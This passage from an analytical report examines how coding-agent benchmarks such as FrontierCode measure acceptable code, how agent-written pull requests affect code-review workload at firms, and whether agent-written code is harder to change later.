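Running the agent's tests on the unfixed code reveals which ones pass without the fix and so don't check it. The web shop's original profile page stored whatever the customer typed. A test that submits `+442079460018` and expects the same number back would pass on that page, so it would fail FrontierCode's check. A test that submits `+44 20 7946 0018` and expects the spaces to be removed would fail on the original page, as it should. But it would also pass with the agent's bloated version, so it would not expose the fallback.

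The scope limits are the most direct check on excess. The short version of the phone change adds a net four lines and the agent's version adds thirteen, so a limit of eight would separate them. This would hold even if the agent put `PhoneNumberService` in a new file, which Wang and colleagues' bloat ratio would have ignored. But if the agent pasted the checks straight into `update_profile`, the change could also add a net four lines and stay within the limit. Only a written criterion, such as "uses the existing phone helper", would catch the duplicated checks.

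For each task, the maintainer marks every criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. Failing a blocker would stop a merge, and blockers can cover scope as well as correctness. Non-blockers, such as readability, affect the score but don't stop a merge. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. Two attempts fail a blocker and score 0%, one meets every criterion and scores 100%, and one clears the blockers but scores 80% because of style problems. The average score is 45%, although half of the attempts would be acceptable. The average cannot exceed the share of attempts that clear all the blockers, and it is usually lower.

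This design avoids some of METR's problems, since the agents have to write tests and stay within the task. But an AI model, rather than a maintainer, judges whether the finished change meets written quality criteria, which the maintainer had to think of beforehand. An unusual kind of overbuilding could go unpenalized if no criterion covered it.

Lu and colleagues looked for such gaps in FrontierCode. The author of each task tried to pass with a deliberately bad solution, and also wrote a valid but unusual one to see whether the criteria were too rigid. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode's rate of wrongly accepted solutions is 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. They do not report how often FrontierCode's verdict on an agent's change matches a maintainer's.

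### Scores from June to November

Cognition has changed the benchmark twice since June 2026. These are the highest scores it or Anthropic reported for each version:

| Reported | Version and tasks | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 1.0, 50 hardest | Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% |
| June 2026 | 1.0, 100 hardest | Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% |
| June 2026 | 1.0, all 150 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.8% |
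| October 2026 | 1.1, 100 hardest | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% |
| October 2026 | 2.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |
| November 2026 | 2.0 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% |

November's 49.1% can't be validly compared with June's 13.4% or with the 51.8% figure, because the tasks and the standards differ. The first comparison would imply that agents had become almost four times as good at writing acceptable code, and the second that they had got slightly worse.

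*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes Cognition's October update to the benchmark. Compared with version 1.1, the new tasks come from 55% more projects and have 43% more blockers, and the reference solutions change 89% more lines. Cognition ran the same eight models on both versions, and every one scored lower on 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell by 9.1 points and Kimi K3's by 26.5. Because the models had not changed, the drop reflects a harder test.

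Version 2.0 also puts more weight on thoroughness. If the same bug exists in two places and the request mentions only one, the agent may have to fix both. This makes the benchmark stricter about doing too little as well as too much, so an agent that keeps its changes small could lose marks.

Scores within one version are easier to compare, but the settings still matter. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports version 2.0 scores of 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable ran at its second-highest effort setting and Carbon at medium. At its highest setting, Fable scored lower and cost an average of $44.70 per task. Because the score combines everything, a model could gain several points by making fewer mistakes while writing just as much surplus code.

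Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and trains its own coding models, so it has a commercial interest in the results. In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised a score of 50.0% on version 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 at a much lower cost. On version 2.0 the same model scored 23.9% and fell from third to sixth of the eight, which suggests that Cognition didn't design the new version to promote its product. A more lasting problem is that outsiders can't check whether the size limits are reasonable or the criteria favour a particular style, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard, so it isn't an independent test.

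### How far maintainers agree

In METR's baseline, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes, even though their own projects had merged all of them. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on one reviewer. Some of the rejections may have occurred because standards had risen, or because a maintainer reading an old change didn't have the original discussion.

Many of the disagreements were probably about finishing touches. The maintainers also estimated each change's progress towards being ready to merge. The human changes averaged about 90%, and around 85% of them scored at least 80%. METR repeated its analysis with 80% progress as the pass mark and again found that the agents scored about half as well as the tests suggested, so small details alone don't explain the gap.

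We can't tell from the 68% figure how often two maintainers would agree about the same change. Two maintainers who each accept 68% of changes would always agree if they objected to the same ones, but only 56% of the time (0.68² + 0.32²) if their objections were unrelated. METR could not tell these cases apart, because Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each and the two from scikit-learn reviewed different changes. With so few reviewers, the projects are also hard to compare. The gap between the test pass rate and the adjusted acceptance rate was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest, but the pytest reviewer may simply have been stricter.

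FrontierCode grades against fixed criteria instead of relying on a reviewer's reaction on the day. This makes grading more consistent but doesn't settle whose standards are right. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that writing the criteria is "inherently subjective". Each maintainer decides what counts as a blocker and how much weight to give everything else, and other contributors and Cognition's researchers review those choices. Another maintainer of the same project might choose different blockers or weights.

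Even human code that a project has merged can be an unreliable standard. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition kept finding subtle faults when it checked the merged code.

### Future cost or present taste

One FrontierCode task shows how hard it can be to tell a real problem from a preference. The agent has to add a `LOG_WARNING` function to a C++ project and use it for every warning. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and the rest directly to the standard error stream, where programs normally print warnings. Users see the same message either way, but the maintainer made this a blocker.

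The objection depends on a forecast that someone will later change `LOG_WARNING`, for example to write to a file. The first line of each long warning would then go to the file, while the rest would still appear on the screen. If nobody ever changes the function, the agent's version will cause almost no trouble. The maintainer can presumably judge better than an outsider how likely such a change is, but neither the rejection nor the score shows whether the forecast was right.

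Other objections are closer to taste, though shared taste can be useful. A project that handles errors one way is easier to search and learn than one that handles them four ways, even if each is fine by itself. METR also points out that open-source standards may shift as agents write and review more code. Maintainers who now reject duplicated code because people will have to keep the copies in sync may stop objecting if agents do that reliably.

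Acceptance seems to be a weak guide to whether a change will cause problems later. *Who Finishes the Job?* followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that those that later needed a fix looked nearly the same as the rest when they were merged. Within a project, the clearest difference was the number of commits the change had taken. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes, which found that a merge is little indication of the quality of the code afterwards.

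These studies cover only changes that maintainers accepted. If maintainers had already rejected the worst ones, the rest would be hard to tell apart, even if the rejections had prevented a lot of trouble. To find out whether they did, researchers would need to build on rejected changes too. They could start with METR's, because many of those passed the tests and were rejected only for code quality. Developers or agents could make the same later changes to the rejected and accepted versions, and researchers could compare how long the work took and how often it failed.

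## How much review work agents create

Acceptance rates don't measure how much review work agents create. Maintainers also spend time reading the changes they reject, and they may ask for several revisions before accepting one.

Agents can add to review work in three ways. Developers may submit more pull requests, the pull requests may be larger, or reviewers may have to send more of them back for correction. Surplus code and comments directly make pull requests larger, and they can also lead to corrections, as when a reviewer asks the developer to use an existing helper function instead of a copy. But more pull requests mean more review work even if each one is as short as it could be.

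### Reviews at several hundred firms

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) measured what happened when software firms adopted AI coding tools. They used records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks engineering teams' work. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms and about 300 million events from January 2021 to March 2026. The events include code changes, calendar entries and tasks in Jira, a program for assigning and tracking work.

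Chen and Stratton used difference-in-differences. Because the firms adopted the tools at different times, the comparison group could include later adopters as well as firms that never adopted one. They argue that the timing depended largely on security checks, legal approval and pilot projects, which have little to do with how fast a firm is growing.

Earlier AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions while a developer works, had small effects, but agents had larger ones. After firms adopted agents, developers added 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. The number of Jira issues they finished did not rise significantly, and the economists ruled out an increase of more than 12%.

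Reviews also took longer, reviewers commented more, and a larger share of pull requests needed revision. The paper's abstract confirms these increases but does not give amounts. The amounts come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the paper's August version. The article also reports that the average size of a pull request did not change significantly, which the abstract does not mention. The article's figures are therefore less certain than those in the paper's introduction.

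Chen and Stratton revised the paper on 14 November, using data from 655 firms up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) summarises the new results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, published in a newsletter on software design.

| Effect of adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% (submission to approval) |
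| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Share with changes requested | From 13% to 25% | – |
| Size of a pull request | No significant change | – |
| Jira issues finished | No significant change | +13.7% (borderline) |

The newer effects are larger, possibly because developers had better agents by August or used them more. The set of firms also changed between versions, so the difference may not be a trend.

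### Pull requests that hardly grew

The paper's figures suggest that the average pull request grew by only about 6%, since there were 30% more lines and 23% more pull requests (1.30 ÷ 1.23 = 1.057). The November figures give almost the same result. This estimate is rough because developers can add code without opening a pull request. But such a small increase is very unlikely to explain why reviews took 49% longer, so padding is probably not the main way agents burden reviewers.

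So extra length explains little of the rise in review time at these firms. Bloat could still explain some of it, because pull requests can contain more surplus code without getting longer. Suppose a team used to submit 100 pull requests a month, each with 100 lines, all necessary. It now gives agents smaller tasks and submits 123 pull requests a month, each still 100 lines long, but with 20 surplus lines. Its reviewers now have 2,460 surplus lines to read every month.

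Line counts also leave out long descriptions and don't show that some lines are harder to review than others. In the phone example, the class with its hidden fallback takes far more thought to review than a list of settings of the same length.

A firm's average pull request size also mixes agents' pull requests with everyone else's. Jellyfish found in earlier research that AI-assisted pull requests contained 18% more code. If a third of a firm's pull requests were AI-assisted and the rest stayed the same size, the average would rise by 6%. But AI may not have caused the 18% difference, since developers may choose to use it for bigger tasks.

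Other studies found clearer growth in pull request size. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer, and the company reached it in the tenth month. The added pull requests were larger, and more of them were new features and bug fixes.

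The load on each reviewer doubled. The company's target of twice as many merged pull requests per engineer would alone produce about that increase if the same people did the reviewing, whatever the size of each pull request. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, but the company did not assign the tools at random, so the exact effect is uncertain.

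*What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that over about a year at Meta, the number of changes each developer submitted per month rose by 51% and the number of lines per change rose by 106%. Each developer therefore submitted about 3.1 times as many lines a month (1.51 × 2.06). Agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Houck writes for DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity. DX's own data showed that the median pull request had grown by 64%.

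Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* compared merged pull requests in the same 261 projects between 2019 and 2026. The typical pull request did not grow between 2019 and 2022, but then grew from 85 lines in 2022 to 124 in 2026. Reviewsaur has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a tool that quizzes reviewers on the code they are about to approve.

These results may be consistent with Chen and Stratton's. Meta and the company with the doubling target pushed developers hard to use AI, while Chen and Stratton counted a firm as an adopter even if many of its developers hardly used the tools. Their averages could therefore understate the changes among heavy users. The figures from Meta, DX and Reviewsaur could instead overstate AI's effect, because they compare one period with another and have no comparison group without AI, so some of the growth might have happened anyway.

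### Why reviewers request more changes

At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back changed far more than their size did. A firm that used to submit 100 pull requests and have 13 sent back would now submit 123 and have about 31 sent back. If the share had stayed at 13%, the extra pull requests would have added only 3 of those 18 additional returns. The higher share adds the other 15.

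Agents may simply submit worse drafts. Even if they do, the number of requested changes does not distinguish bugs from unnecessary code, because a request to add a missing check and a request to remove an unneeded class each count as one change.

The firms may also have made their approval rules stricter. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton about outages caused by AI-generated code. The engineer's firm then required a senior engineer to approve all such code. According to Pipeline Mag, the junior's project had only one senior engineer who could approve changes, and who looked at the junior's work about once a week. A rule like this would lengthen reviews and probably lead to more requested changes, even if the code was no worse than before.

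This is one account from 21 interviews, so it can't show how many firms changed their rules. The two explanations also overlap, because the firm tightened its rules after AI-generated code had failed. A difference-in-differences analysis can't separate them if firms changed their rules when they adopted agents. Researchers could separate the two by having the same reviewers apply one standard to a mixed set of pull requests from before and after adoption, with dates and authors removed.

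A change in the type of work could have a similar effect. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, found that maintainers accepted 82.1% of agents' documentation changes but only 66.1% of their new-feature changes. If developers use agents to build more features, as at the company with the doubling target, reviewers will probably request more changes even if the agents do each type of task as well as before.

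The rise in comments is also hard to interpret because AI tools now write some of them. According to Pipeline Mag, nearly 80% of the firms had used an AI reviewer by March 2026, and these tools wrote 23.3% of the comments. For example, a firm might have gone from 100 comments a month, all written by people, to 135 for the same number of pull requests. If AI wrote 23.3% of the 135, people wrote about 104, hardly more than before. This is only a possibility, because the article doesn't make clear whether the 35% increase includes AI comments. Even if AI wrote most of the extra comments, someone still had to read them and decide what to do.

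### Waiting time and working time

With 23% more pull requests, each taking 49% longer to review, total review time would be about 1.83 times what it was (1.23 × 1.49). Reviewers would do 83% more work only if review time means time spent reviewing, not time elapsed. A review that starts on Monday afternoon and ends on Tuesday morning may span 18 hours but involve only 20 minutes of work.

Waiting can increase even when each review takes the same amount of work. In a simple model of a queue, where pull requests arrive at random and one reviewer deals with them in turn, the average time from submission to the end of the review is:

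average time in days = 1 ÷ (reviews the reviewer can do per day − pull requests arriving per day)

If a reviewer can do 10 reviews a day and receives 6 pull requests, the average time to review one, including waiting, is 1 ÷ (10 − 6), or 0.25 days. With 23% more pull requests, 7.38 arrive each day and the average rises to 1 ÷ (10 − 7.38), or 0.38 days. That increase of about 53% is slightly more than the 49% at Chen and Stratton's firms, although the reviewer spends no longer on each pull request. Real teams don't work like this model, but it shows that the number of pull requests alone could produce most or all of the delay, though it would not explain why reviewers send a larger share back.

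Corrections also make reviews take longer. Most of the added time is spent waiting for the author to revise the code, perhaps the next day, and then for the reviewer to return to it.

In the November version, pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and the active review that followed took 58.5% longer. The active review time may still include hours when the reviewer is waiting for the author's revisions. If it were all working time, total review labour would have more than doubled (1.357 × 1.585 = 2.15).

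But according to Woodruff, Chen and Stratton estimate that review labour rose by only 43.4%, while coding labour fell by 22.7%. Since the number of pull requests rose by 35.7%, review labour per pull request rose by about 6% (1.434 / 1.357). Woodruff does not explain how the economists made these estimates, which may depend on assumptions in their model. If they are roughly right, most of the extra review work came from the increase in pull requests, and elapsed review time greatly overstates how much harder each one was to review.

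Firms may find it hard to add reviewers quickly. In 82.8% of the reviews in the November data, the reviewer already knew that part of the code. A new employee would first have to learn it.

### From commits to releases

The extra code that AI tools produce has to pass review, testing and other steps before anyone can use it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines how much of it gets through. The study matched GitHub developers who started using AI tools with similar developers who had not, and followed both groups over time. The version that the National Bureau of Economic Research published in May covers more than 100,000 developers.

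The economists separate three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as someone types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work alone on an assigned task. The effects are cumulative because developers who adopt a newer tool have usually adopted the earlier ones too. The figures for lines, pull requests and releases in this table come from *MIT与沃顿研究* (2026), a summary in the Chinese business publication 虎嗅网. IT Brew gives the same figures for interactive agents.

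| Tools adopted | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +40% | – | +10% |
| Interactive agents as well | +741% | +140% | +65% | +20% |
| Autonomous agents as well | – | +180% | – | See below |

With interactive agents, developers wrote 8.4 times as many lines and made 2.4 times as many commits, but published only 1.2 times as many releases. That is about 3.5 times as many lines per commit. Unlike Chen and Stratton's study, this one suggests that individual changes became much larger. Not all of those lines created work for reviewers, because many people on GitHub work alone and merge their own code.

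Sources disagree on whether the study estimated an effect on releases for developers who also used autonomous agents. The May abstract gives an increase of 30%, compared with 50% for the number of projects and 180% for commits. However, MIT Sloan reports that the economists did not calculate a release effect for autonomous agents because these agents cannot release software directly. According to Pipeline Mag, a later version covers more than 500,000 developers and estimates that autonomous agents increased commits by 240%, projects by 80% and releases by 30%.

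Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily one can replace the other. At 0, extra AI is useless without a matching increase in human effort, and higher values mean that AI can replace people more easily. With a value of 0.25, and equal weight on AI and human effort, the usual formula is:

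output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI's contribution and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. If AI's contribution rises by 180%, to 2.8, and human effort stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI could raise output by no more than 26%. The equal weights are only an example, but they show how a large gain in one step can produce a small gain overall.

Review does not account for all of the missing releases, because developers also have to test, combine and package changes, and decide when to publish them. A release may also contain more than it used to, in which case a count of releases understates the gain. The economists also found more new apps in four app stores but no increase in total use, and faster review would not necessarily increase it.

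In the November version of Chen and Stratton's model, simulated software output rises 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. A five-year forecast for a technology that changes this quickly could easily be wrong. Still, the difference between the two results shows why managers may want faster reviews, whether or not anyone has found a way to keep them careful.

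### When reviewers do not spend more time

Extra code creates extra review work only if somebody reviews it. Woodruff wrote that most teams respond to large amounts of AI-written code by approving it with hardly a look, but withdrew the claim after reading the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper. At the firms studied, reviewers commented more and bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff also suspects that these firms, which pay for engineering analytics, are more disciplined than most, and points out that bug reports are not the same as outages.

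Public records suggest that reviewers elsewhere are less careful. In the projects that Reviewsaur studied, 62% of approvals came without comment, 8.5 percentage points more than in early 2022. Reviewers requested changes to only 1 in 23 merged pull requests. Pull requests with more than 1,000 lines got about a quarter as much attention per line as medium-sized ones, so a very large change may get a less thorough review as well as a longer one. Reviewers who approve without comment may still have read the code carefully or discussed it somewhere else. Reviewsaur also counted 509 approvals that came too quickly for anyone to have read the code, but that is a small number in a study of 77,949 pull requests.

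Many pull requests from coding agents have no recorded human review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 that developers merged in May and early June 2026, in projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least 10 GitHub stars. GitHub showed no human reviewer for 44.3% of them. The share with a human reviewer ranged from 33.3% for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor. Some developers had probably checked the code while working with the agent, without GitHub recording it. Treude and Baltes describe this gap in the records.

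LeadDev reports on a University of Chicago study in which organisations that made Cursor's agent their default merged 39% more pull requests, with no significant rise in reverts soon afterwards. The study compared 24 organisations that had adopted the agent with only eight that had not. Counting reverts also misses most effects of bloat, since teams rarely undo a working change just because it duplicates a function.

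One company, Imprint, reports much larger gains. Its average engineer merges four times as many pull requests as two years ago, according to *Speeding up code review with `small-change`* (2026). Incidents fell by 42% from one half-year to the next, and critical ones by 78%. Better testing or systems may explain some of that fall, which also covers a much shorter time than the rise in merging. Still, it is evidence that a team can merge far more changes without breaking more.

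### What developers report

Developers at a large multinational software company described a heavier review burden from the number and size of AI-assisted pull requests, and from submitters who did not take enough responsibility for their code. Murphy-Hill (2026) interviewed 24 people and surveyed 2,590 at the company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*.

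If a developer doesn't check an agent's work, the reviewer has to. In the phone example, the developer could have read the fifteen lines first, noticed the copied checks and asked the agent for the six-line version. The reviewer would then have had a shorter change to read and probably nothing to send back. When the developer submits the agent's first attempt instead, the reviewer has to find the problem, explain it and look at the code again. The total work may be the same either way, but the reviewer does more of it when the developer skips the check.

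Developers who used AI for reviewing did not report less difficulty keeping up with the number of pull requests. AI reviewers may still help, because the teams with the longest queues may have been the most likely to try them. The strategies developers found most useful were organisational support and resources for review, having authors check more of their work before they submit it, and saving reviewers' attention for the most important concerns, which are increasingly design and intent.

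## Is agent-written code harder to change?

Reviewers can only predict whether surplus code will cause trouble later. Three controlled experiments tested this kind of prediction by having people or agents change existing code and recording how the work went. In *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), developers extended code that others had written with or without AI help. In the two newer experiments, agents made the changes.

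| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What they kept the same | Who made the later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borg and colleagues | Whether the first developer used AI | The application and both tasks | People without AI |
| *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* | Whether a person or an agent wrote the existing functions | The later task, its tests and the agent doing it | Agents |
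| *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* | How many problems a code checker found in the project | What the project does, the tasks and the agent | An agent |

### People extending code written with AI help

The experiment by Borg and colleagues ran from October 2024 to January 2025, before coding agents were in wide use. It used RecipeFinder, a Java web application with about 2,500 lines of code, and had two phases:

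1. Developers added a feature to the application. They submitted 76 working solutions, 39 written with AI help and 37 without.
2. Each of 75 other developers received one of these solutions at random and extended it without using AI. The work included adding cost to the recipe search. Forty people extended AI-assisted code and 35 extended the other code.

About 95% of the participants were professional developers. The researchers recorded how long the second phase took and how much of the code the final tests ran. They also calculated CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when code is duplicated, deeply nested or otherwise hard to follow. Borg's employer, CodeScene, sells the software that calculates the score.

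| Result of the second phase | AI-assisted code | Other code |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average CodeHealth | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of lines that tests ran | 70% | 70% |
| Average self-rated productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. People who extended AI-assisted code typically finished 37 minutes sooner, but the data are consistent with anything from 90 minutes sooner to 38 minutes later. The second phase had 75 people instead of the 128 or more the researchers wanted, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that AI-assisted code is much harder to change, but it could easily have missed a small increase in difficulty.

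A second analysis, of code from people who used AI habitually, estimated that extending their AI-assisted code took 12.6% less time, with a plausible range from 46% less to 33% more. The chance that AI help had made the later work faster was 76% if the researchers started from neutral assumptions and about 38% if they started from pessimistic ones.

Time was a rough measure. Almost half of participants took breaks or worked in several sittings, so the researchers asked many of them to estimate their working time to the nearest half hour. The times also included setting up tools and learning an unfamiliar framework. One person spent 1.5 hours on the task but thought the code changes had probably taken less than 5 minutes. If so little of the time is spent changing code, a real difference in how long two versions take to change will be hard to detect.

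The CodeHealth scores have a similar weakness because they cover the whole application, while developers in the second phase typically added fewer than 100 lines. Individual warnings differ more between the two groups, though not always in the same direction. People extending AI-assisted code made an already complex function worse in 55% of solutions, compared with 31% for the other code. They also removed that kind of problem more often, in 20% of solutions versus 9%.

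The main limitation for this report is that the AI-assisted code mostly wasn't bloated. The typical solution added 123 lines with AI help and 166 without it. But four people using AI added more than 2,000 lines each, while nobody without AI added more than 660. The largest solution added 10,788 lines, about 90% of them comments, tests and a styling library. Somebody extended that solution, but nobody extended another of the four, which added 3,094 lines. So few cases can't show how bloat affects later work, which Borg and colleagues list as a question for future research.

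The tools were also different from today's agents. Most participants who used AI worked with GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, and nobody handed the entire task to an autonomous agent. The AI users had chosen to use AI, and they included slightly more Java beginners than the other group. The researchers adjusted for Java skill, but other differences between the groups could have affected the code.

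### The same task on human and agent code

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, from June 2026, introduces a method called CodeThread for comparing human and agent code as a starting point for later work. It turns an ordinary benchmark task, with a reported issue and a set of tests, into two linked tasks:

1. The researchers empty the functions that the task concerns. They keep each function's signature, which is its name and the inputs it takes.
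2. An AI model writes instructions for restoring the missing code, and an agent follows them. The agent's version must pass the project's existing tests but still fail the tests for the reported issue. Otherwise the researchers drop the task.
3. An agent using the same model then tries to fix the issue twice, starting once from the agent's version and once from the original human code.
4. The benchmark's tests decide whether each attempt succeeded.

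The researchers did this with four models and four benchmarks. The second step left a different set of tasks for each model, so the main comparison uses only the 406 tasks common to all four. This table shows the change in the share of issues fixed, in percentage points, when an agent worked on agent code instead of human code. The numbers of tasks and the bottom row are calculated from the paper's figures.

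| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |
| All four | 406 | −6.2 | 0.0 | −9.6 | −6.2 |

Agents did worse on agent code than on human code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, better in three and equally well in one. The largest drop, 13.1 points, was for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro, where it fixed 117 issues on human code and 83 on code it had written itself. GPT-5 fixed 187 issues either way.

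Some of the individual figures mean very little. FeatBench had only 16 shared tasks, so GPT-5's 12.5-point drop is a difference of two tasks and Claude's 6.2-point gain is a difference of one. Each gap on SWE-bench Multilingual is also one task. The agents made only one attempt from each starting point, and the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next.

The pooled results are more convincing. Across all the tasks each model attempted, the agent succeeded from one starting point and failed from the other in 454 cases. Human code was the successful starting point in 64.3% of them, about 292 cases compared with 162. If it made no difference who wrote the code, the split should have been close to even. Luck is a very unlikely explanation, even allowing for the repetition of many tasks across models. But in more than four in five comparisons, the agent succeeded from both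 starting points or failed from both.

The average drop was 4.1 points for bug fixes, 6.3 for new features and 8.2 for refactoring. The quality of existing code may therefore matter more when a task involves reorganising it, but there were only 70 refactoring tasks, and GPT-5 did slightly better on agent code in those.

### An option that did not open

The researchers then looked for features that predicted which starting point would succeed in these split cases. The length and complexity of the agent's first change did not help predict this. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how a function checked its inputs or handled errors, for example by adding a check, substituting a default value or catching an error that the human-written code would have passed on.

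The odds ratio for such alterations was 1.83, with a wide plausible range of 1.15 to 2.92. For example, if human code was the successful starting point in 60 of every 100 split cases where the agent had left this behaviour alone, a ratio of 1.83 would raise that to about 73 of every 100 where the agent had altered it. An AI model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, classified which changes counted as alterations. A person who checked 50 of its classifications agreed with 48, and a second AI judge gave a similar ratio of 1.70.

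In one of the failures, the code was part of a web interface written in TypeScript. It went wrong as follows:

1. In the human code, a user could click an option to open a dialog box.
2. When the agent restored the function, it gave the option a `disabled` property that the human code did not have. Clicking the option no longer opened the dialog.
3. The existing tests passed anyway, so the agent's version stayed in the experiment.
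4. The follow-on issue involved adding another option. The agent left the first `disabled` property in place and gave the new option one as well.
5. All nine tests for the issue failed because the dialog never appeared.

A property like this takes up very little space in the code, so it would barely affect a measure of length or complexity. Similarly, the fallback in the phone example is only a few lines long, but a developer who copied `PhoneNumberService` for another page would also copy the code that silently discards invalid input.

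Other failures had the same basic cause. In a C program, the human-written function reported failure to its caller, but the agent's version searched the error message for certain words and, if it found them, printed the error and continued. In a Python program, the agent left out a check that rejected calls with two lists. Agents can therefore cause later failures by leaving out a needed check as well as by adding an unnecessary one.

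Altered behaviour directly explained only a minority of the failures. The researchers had an AI judge examine 262 cases in which the second change succeeded only when it started from the human's code, and the agent's first version differed in more than style. That difference was still fully present after the second change in 86% of the cases, but the judge found that it caused the failing test in only 54 (20.6%) and attributed 195 failures to something else.

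These 54 cases could still account for much of the overall gap. Agent code was the successful starting point in 162 split cases. If those were all due to chance, chance probably also produced about 162 of the 292 cases favouring human code. That would leave roughly 130 to explain, and the 54 traced failures would be about two fifths of them. This calculation is rough because agent code may really have been easier to build on in some of the 162 cases.

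### Hidden bugs and hard-to-change code

It's debatable whether failures like the disabled option show that agent code is hard to change. The agent's first version was arguably already wrong, and the existing tests missed the mistake. The next developer has to deal with the problem either way, but incorrect code and code that is hard to change need different remedies. Better tests would catch a disabled option but wouldn't help with a needless class.

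The comparison also favours human code in one respect, because the project's developers wrote the tests for the follow-on issue to work with that code. If the agent's version raised a different but equally sensible error, a later test might fail because it checks for the original one. The models may also have seen the human code of public projects during training, which could make it easier for them to extend.

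The experiment may also have favored agents because it excluded agent code that failed the existing tests and stopped every chain after one later change. The human-written starting code may have been imperfect too, since each project still had the reported bug or lacked the requested feature.

Above all, CodeThread left the agents little room to overbuild. They had to keep the existing signatures, and their instructions named the functions to fill in and listed the steps to follow. The first task involved about four functions in two files on average. Under these constraints, an agent is unlikely to add a layer of classes, add a package or duplicate existing code it failed to find. The results are therefore better evidence about small differences in behaviour than about the bloat people usually complain about.

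### Clean and messy versions of the same project

*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (May 2026) comes closer to testing untidy code. In it, SonarSource, which sells code-quality tools, defined cleanliness by how few problems its own checker, SonarQube, found in a project.

The study used clean and messy versions of six projects written mainly in Java or Python. For three of them, agents made clean code worse by merging helper functions into the code that called them, duplicating logic and adding dead code, which never runs. For the other three, agents started with messier code and fixed the problems that SonarQube had found. Both versions of each project had to pass the same tests, or those tests adapted to the new structure. In one pair, SonarQube found 94 problems in the clean version and 2,825 in the messy one.

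Three of the projects were private, so the model could not have seen their code in training. The researchers prepared 33 tasks whose descriptions named no files or functions, so the agent had to find where to make each change. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted every task ten times on each version, for 660 runs in total.

The agent passed about the same share of hidden tests on clean code (91.3%) as on messy code (92.1%). On clean code, it read 7.1% fewer tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) and wrote 8.5% fewer. It also returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. The researchers interpret these returns as a sign that the agent was unsure about its earlier edits.

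The saving depended heavily on the type of task:

| Type of task | Tasks | Tokens read on clean code | Distinct files read | Returns to edited files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes across several modules | 14 | −10.7% | −0.6% | −50.8% |
| Changes in one very complex function or class | 13 | +1.8% | +11.2% | −20.2% |
| Simple changes where both versions were identical | 6 | +3.8% | +2.0% | −75.0% |

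The simple changes served as a control. Return visits fell 75% on these changes, but that fall came from just three visits in one task. The agent also read 3.8% more on the clean versions even though the relevant code was the same, which shows how much the figures can move for reasons unrelated to cleanliness. That makes the overall saving of 7.1% look less reliable.

Results for individual tasks varied even more. Among the non-control tasks, the agent read less on the clean version in 16 and more in 11, with differences from 47% less to 44% more.
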